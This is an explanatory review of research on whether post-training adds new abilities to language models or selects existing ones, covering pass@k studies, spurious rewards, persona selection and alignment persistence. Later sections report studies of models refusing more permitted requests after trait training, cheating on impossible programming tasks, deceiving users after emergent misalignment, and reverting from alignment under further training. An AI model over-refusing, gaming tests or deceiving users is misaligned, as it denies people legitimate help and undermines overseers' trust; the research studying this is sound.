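In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases.

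The opposing view is that enough reinforcement learning can create skills the base model lacks, much as Go programs have discovered new strategies by playing against themselves. The two sides are often talking about different kinds of training. *LIMA* was about SFT and chat answers, while most of the evidence on new skills comes from RLVR.

If training only selects among existing abilities, the base model should be able to solve every problem the trained model solves, given a better prompt or a realistic number of attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model can't solve under those conditions. The number of attempts has to be limited because even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof.

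### Counting attempts with pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to a problem is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves A 30 percent of the time and B 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time but B only 0.1 percent of the time. The averages over the two problems are:

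| Model | $k = 1$ | $k = 8$ | $k = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 55% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% | 61% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model usually fails to solve B.

In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate

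$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If only one of 256 sampled answers is correct, the estimate is 0.5 at $k = 128$ and 1 at $k = 256$. At the largest $k$, a problem can therefore count as solved because of a single lucky sample.

### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics problems with images. The trained models won at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

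They also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on the easier MATH-500.

| Steps of GRPO | Omni-MATH, $k = 1$ | Omni-MATH, $k = 256$ | MATH-500, $k = 1$ | MATH-500, $k = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
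| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain at $k = 1$ and barely lowered the score at $k = 256$. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained 3.2 points at $k = 1$ on Omni-MATH and lost 4.4 at $k = 256$. In a comparison of six algorithms, three, including PPO, finished level with the base model or slightly above it at $k = 256$ on these problems. In this experiment, coverage fell mainly because training continued after most of the gain at $k = 1$ had been made. A small KL penalty didn't prevent this. The penalised model did about as well as the unpenalised one at $k = 1$ but much worse at $k = 128$.

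The lists of solved problems are also evidence that training selects among existing abilities. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a set of programming problems, the starting chat model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, but one of those 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved.

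Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. They measured the base model's perplexity, the exponential of its average next-token loss, and found that the trained model's answers were about as predictable as the base model's own most typical answers. The test used only two problems, and an average can hide one decisive token. If the base model gave one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token would raise the answer's perplexity by only about 1.4 percent.

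By contrast, a model trained by SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek R1 scored higher than its base model at every $k$. This result counts against the broadest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. SFT can add abilities if its examples contain solutions the base model would rarely find.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k at large $k$ can therefore mislead for problems with numeric answers. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. In the two-problem example, the trained model covers one problem at τ = 0.5 and the base model covers none. At τ = 0.01, the base model covers both and the trained model still covers only one. Cover@τ discounts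 lucky guesses, but at a high τ it measures reliability, which both sides agree RLVR improves.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version on five mathematics tests, using a small reasoning model to grade the solutions. The base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while the trained model's reasoning was consistently sound. This result depends on the grader, which might grade solutions more leniently when they are written in the style of a reasoning model.

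Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read solutions by hand. On the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved at all, they found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. But correct reasoning is difficult to judge, and one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two errors. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model uses a valid formula but adds up the possessions as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so its answer of 73 is correct.

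The programming results showed the same pattern as the mathematics results, and they are harder to dismiss because it is nearly impossible for a program to pass every test by luck.

### Does longer training reach new problems?

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA challenged this conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with a KL penalty and a reference model that they occasionally replaced with a recent version of the policy. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and coverage sometimes shrank where it was already strong. The starting model had itself been distilled from R1, so the study doesn't show whether RLVR can add abilities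 to a model that has only been pretrained.

More training steps reduced coverage in Yue and colleagues' run but not overall in *ProRL*, so the length of training alone doesn't determine the outcome. *ProRL*'s wider range of tasks and its changes of reference model may matter, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which differences are responsible.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the loss of coverage by looking at which problems the training works on. The effect of a small increase in $p$ on pass@k is

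$$\frac{\partial\,\text{pass@}k}{\partial p} = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

which falls very quickly as $p$ grows. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent lifts its pass@256 from 23 to 40 percent. Raising it from 12.5 to 90 percent makes no visible difference, because pass@256 is already nearly 100 percent. When training samples eight answers per problem, even a problem with one correct answer probably has little left to gain at $k = 256$. Updates on it can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already prefers.

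In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the data, the model's average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent with one attempt per problem, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both tests.

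Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary RLVR made some of them solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so pass@256 fell. A falling pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that training added nothing. A newly solved problem may not reflect a new ability either, because 256 failures show with 95 percent confidence only that the base model's success rate is below about 1.2 percent. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all 256 in 77 percent of cases.

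The gains from training only on failures are also ambiguous. If all eight answers are wrong, the update can only lower the probability of those answers. It includes no correct solution, so the freed probability must go to alternatives the model already had. That is a form of selection, even if it lets the model solve more problems.

Chen and colleagues used this analysis to design a method that trains mostly on problems with few or no correct samples. At $k = 256$, it matched the base model on one test and beat it by less than half a point on two others. It beat it by 10 points on AIME 2025, but that is only three problems out of 30. The method mostly prevents losses relative to the base model, and it reduces accuracy somewhat at $k = 1$.

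*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds the losses among problems the base model rarely solves. Eight samples for such a problem usually contain no correct answer, so training can converge on a wrong approach before the model samples the right one. In GRPO, a group of eight wrong answers produces no update, so the losses there presumably come from updates on other problems, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

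The result can depend on the training algorithm. On AIME 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model solved 33.3 percent of the problems within 16 attempts. It solved 40.0 percent after GRPO and 63.3 percent after the method by Kim and colleagues, which favours unexpected steps in correct answers. That method also stayed ahead of GRPO up to 256 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its full title that an ordered series of training problems can take a model "beyond the base model".

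### When small improvements multiply

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. If a problem needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. With 256 attempts, its chance of solving the problem at least once is about 0.02 percent. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the model solves the 20-step problem about 12 percent of the time.

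No single step was new to the model, so training only strengthened existing skills. In practice, though, the model can now do something it couldn't do before. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one fits better depends on whether "ability" means having the component skills or combining them reliably. The steps in real tasks are rarely independent, so the exact numbers would differ.

Studies of what changes during RLVR mostly find sharpening. *Sparse but Critical* found that the tokens RLVR promotes were usually among the base model's leading candidates. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the improvement comes from changes to the final output distribution, and that training did not reshape the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings fit the multiplication argument, because many small increases in token probability can together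 make a long solution thousands of times more likely.

### Random rewards that improve one model family

To teach new skills, RLVR would need rewards that contain information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of faulty reward and measuring the gain on MATH-500 in percentage points.

| Reward given for | Gain |
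|---|---|
| correct answers | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| wrong answers | 24.1 |
| nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| the right format | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards generally did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models, so the effect of the same training signal depended heavily on the base model.

On average, random rewards shouldn't move the logits, for the same reason that a constant reward doesn't. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, whose upper limit restricts only the less likely tokens. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often worked through problems by writing Python code, which was never run, and its answers were more accurate when they included code. Training raised the share of such answers from 65 to more than 90 percent. Without clipping, random rewards no longer helped.

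*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the text word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate was zero. When the researchers used newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data, correct rewards improved the model, but random or wrong rewards did not.

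The two explanations are compatible. Clipping can explain how a random reward strengthens an existing tendency, and contamination can explain why that tendency included correct answers to this test. Under both explanations, training brought out something the model had already learned in pretraining.

Formatting probably contributes as well. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any box in the text raised the base model's scores on every test. They attribute part of the gain from short RLVR runs to better answer presentation.

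Contamination also complicates the pass@k dispute. A base model that has memorised solutions may produce them occasionally in 256 attempts, which would make its abilities look broader than they are. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems, where the evidence of memorisation is strongest. Their AIME 2025 results are less likely to be affected because the model predates the test. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover with Llama and on programming problems, some of which appeared after the models' release, so contamination can't easily explain the whole pattern.

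### What carries over to human preferences

No program can mark a poem or a piece of advice as correct, so pass@k has no direct equivalent for classic RLHF. The closest is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the starting model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. In the overoptimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues, this raised the true score without training the starting model further. Selection alone may therefore achieve much of what PPO achieves against a reward model. PPO may still reach answers that the starting model wouldn't produce in a realistic number of attempts.

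The superficial alignment hypothesis fits preference training better than it fits training for reasoning. Preference data mostly reward qualities such as tone and helpfulness, and pretraining data already contain many examples of both. InstructGPT received better ratings but scored lower on several tests of ability, which is hard to interpret as new skill. But few researchers have tested for new skills after preference training, so the lack of evidence for them is only a weak reason to think none develop.

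### Selecting a character

The same question applies to a model's character. Marks and colleagues (2026) propose the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters during pretraining. Post-training then brings out one of them, the assistant, and refines its traits. If they are right, training on one trait will also change others, because the traits belong to the same character.

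*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) starts from this account. It cites studies of emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code, for example, also began to deceive users and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In one of these studies, Wang and colleagues found directions in the activations that correspond to toxic characters, and pushing the activations along them increased misbehaviour on many tasks. The steering experiments with the assistant axis also suggest that the base model supplies much of the character.

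Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. A language model wrote realistic conversations for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including medicine and law. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward. This method differs from classic RLHF, in which people compare answers, and from the usual form of RLVR, which checks a mathematical result.

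The team trained one model on 5 percent trait conversations and 95 percent ordinary reinforcement learning data, and a second model on ordinary data only, with the same amount of compute. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and three declines were significant.

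Three control experiments make the result more informative:

- A model trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.
- A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations.
- When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model improved significantly on none of ten evaluations. Rewarding the traits improved seven.

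The last control shows that the conversations alone weren't enough and that the rewards mattered.

Part of the change is greater caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 percent of the requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2 percent, and 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. But when only answers where neither model refused were compared, it did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. If the average gain of 9.1 points weights all 53 evaluations equally, the gain on the other 37, which are artificial, was about 11.5 points, so those tests probably overstate the benefit to users.

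The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. A change of character wouldn't obviously improve programming, so the two runs may have differed in other ways.

These results show that trait training generalises, but not that it does so by selecting a persona from pretraining. The model could have learned a general habit of honest reporting that many of the evaluations test, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations may share such features. They didn't examine the models' internals or repeat the experiment with different base models. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.107, which is more than chance but far less than one would expect if a single good or bad character determined them all.

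A better test would vary pretraining. If training selects a persona, two base models that learned different associations between traits should generalise differently when trained on the same trait rewards. *Similar Models Learn Differently* offers some support, since models that differed only in late pretraining came to refuse at different rates after identical DPO training.

### Drifting back under further training

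Ji, Wang and colleagues examine how lasting such changes are in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, because text that the model gives a higher probability takes fewer bits to store. Their theory predicts that further training worsens the compression of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They compare this to springs joined in a row, where the same pull stretches the weakest spring most. The pretraining dataset is much larger than the alignment dataset, so the model should lose its alignment first and move back towards its pretrained distribution.

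Their experiments, mainly with SFT, agree with this prediction. Models returned towards their earlier behaviour more easily than they had left it, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Each reversal required new training. The experiments don't establish how strong the effect would be after large-scale RLVR or classic RLHF.

At first sight, the trait study seems to suggest the opposite. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their trait-trained model to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Either the trait rewards or reinforcement learning in general could have caused the difference. Applying the same harmful fine-tuning to the model trained only on ordinary reinforcement learning data would distinguish these explanations.
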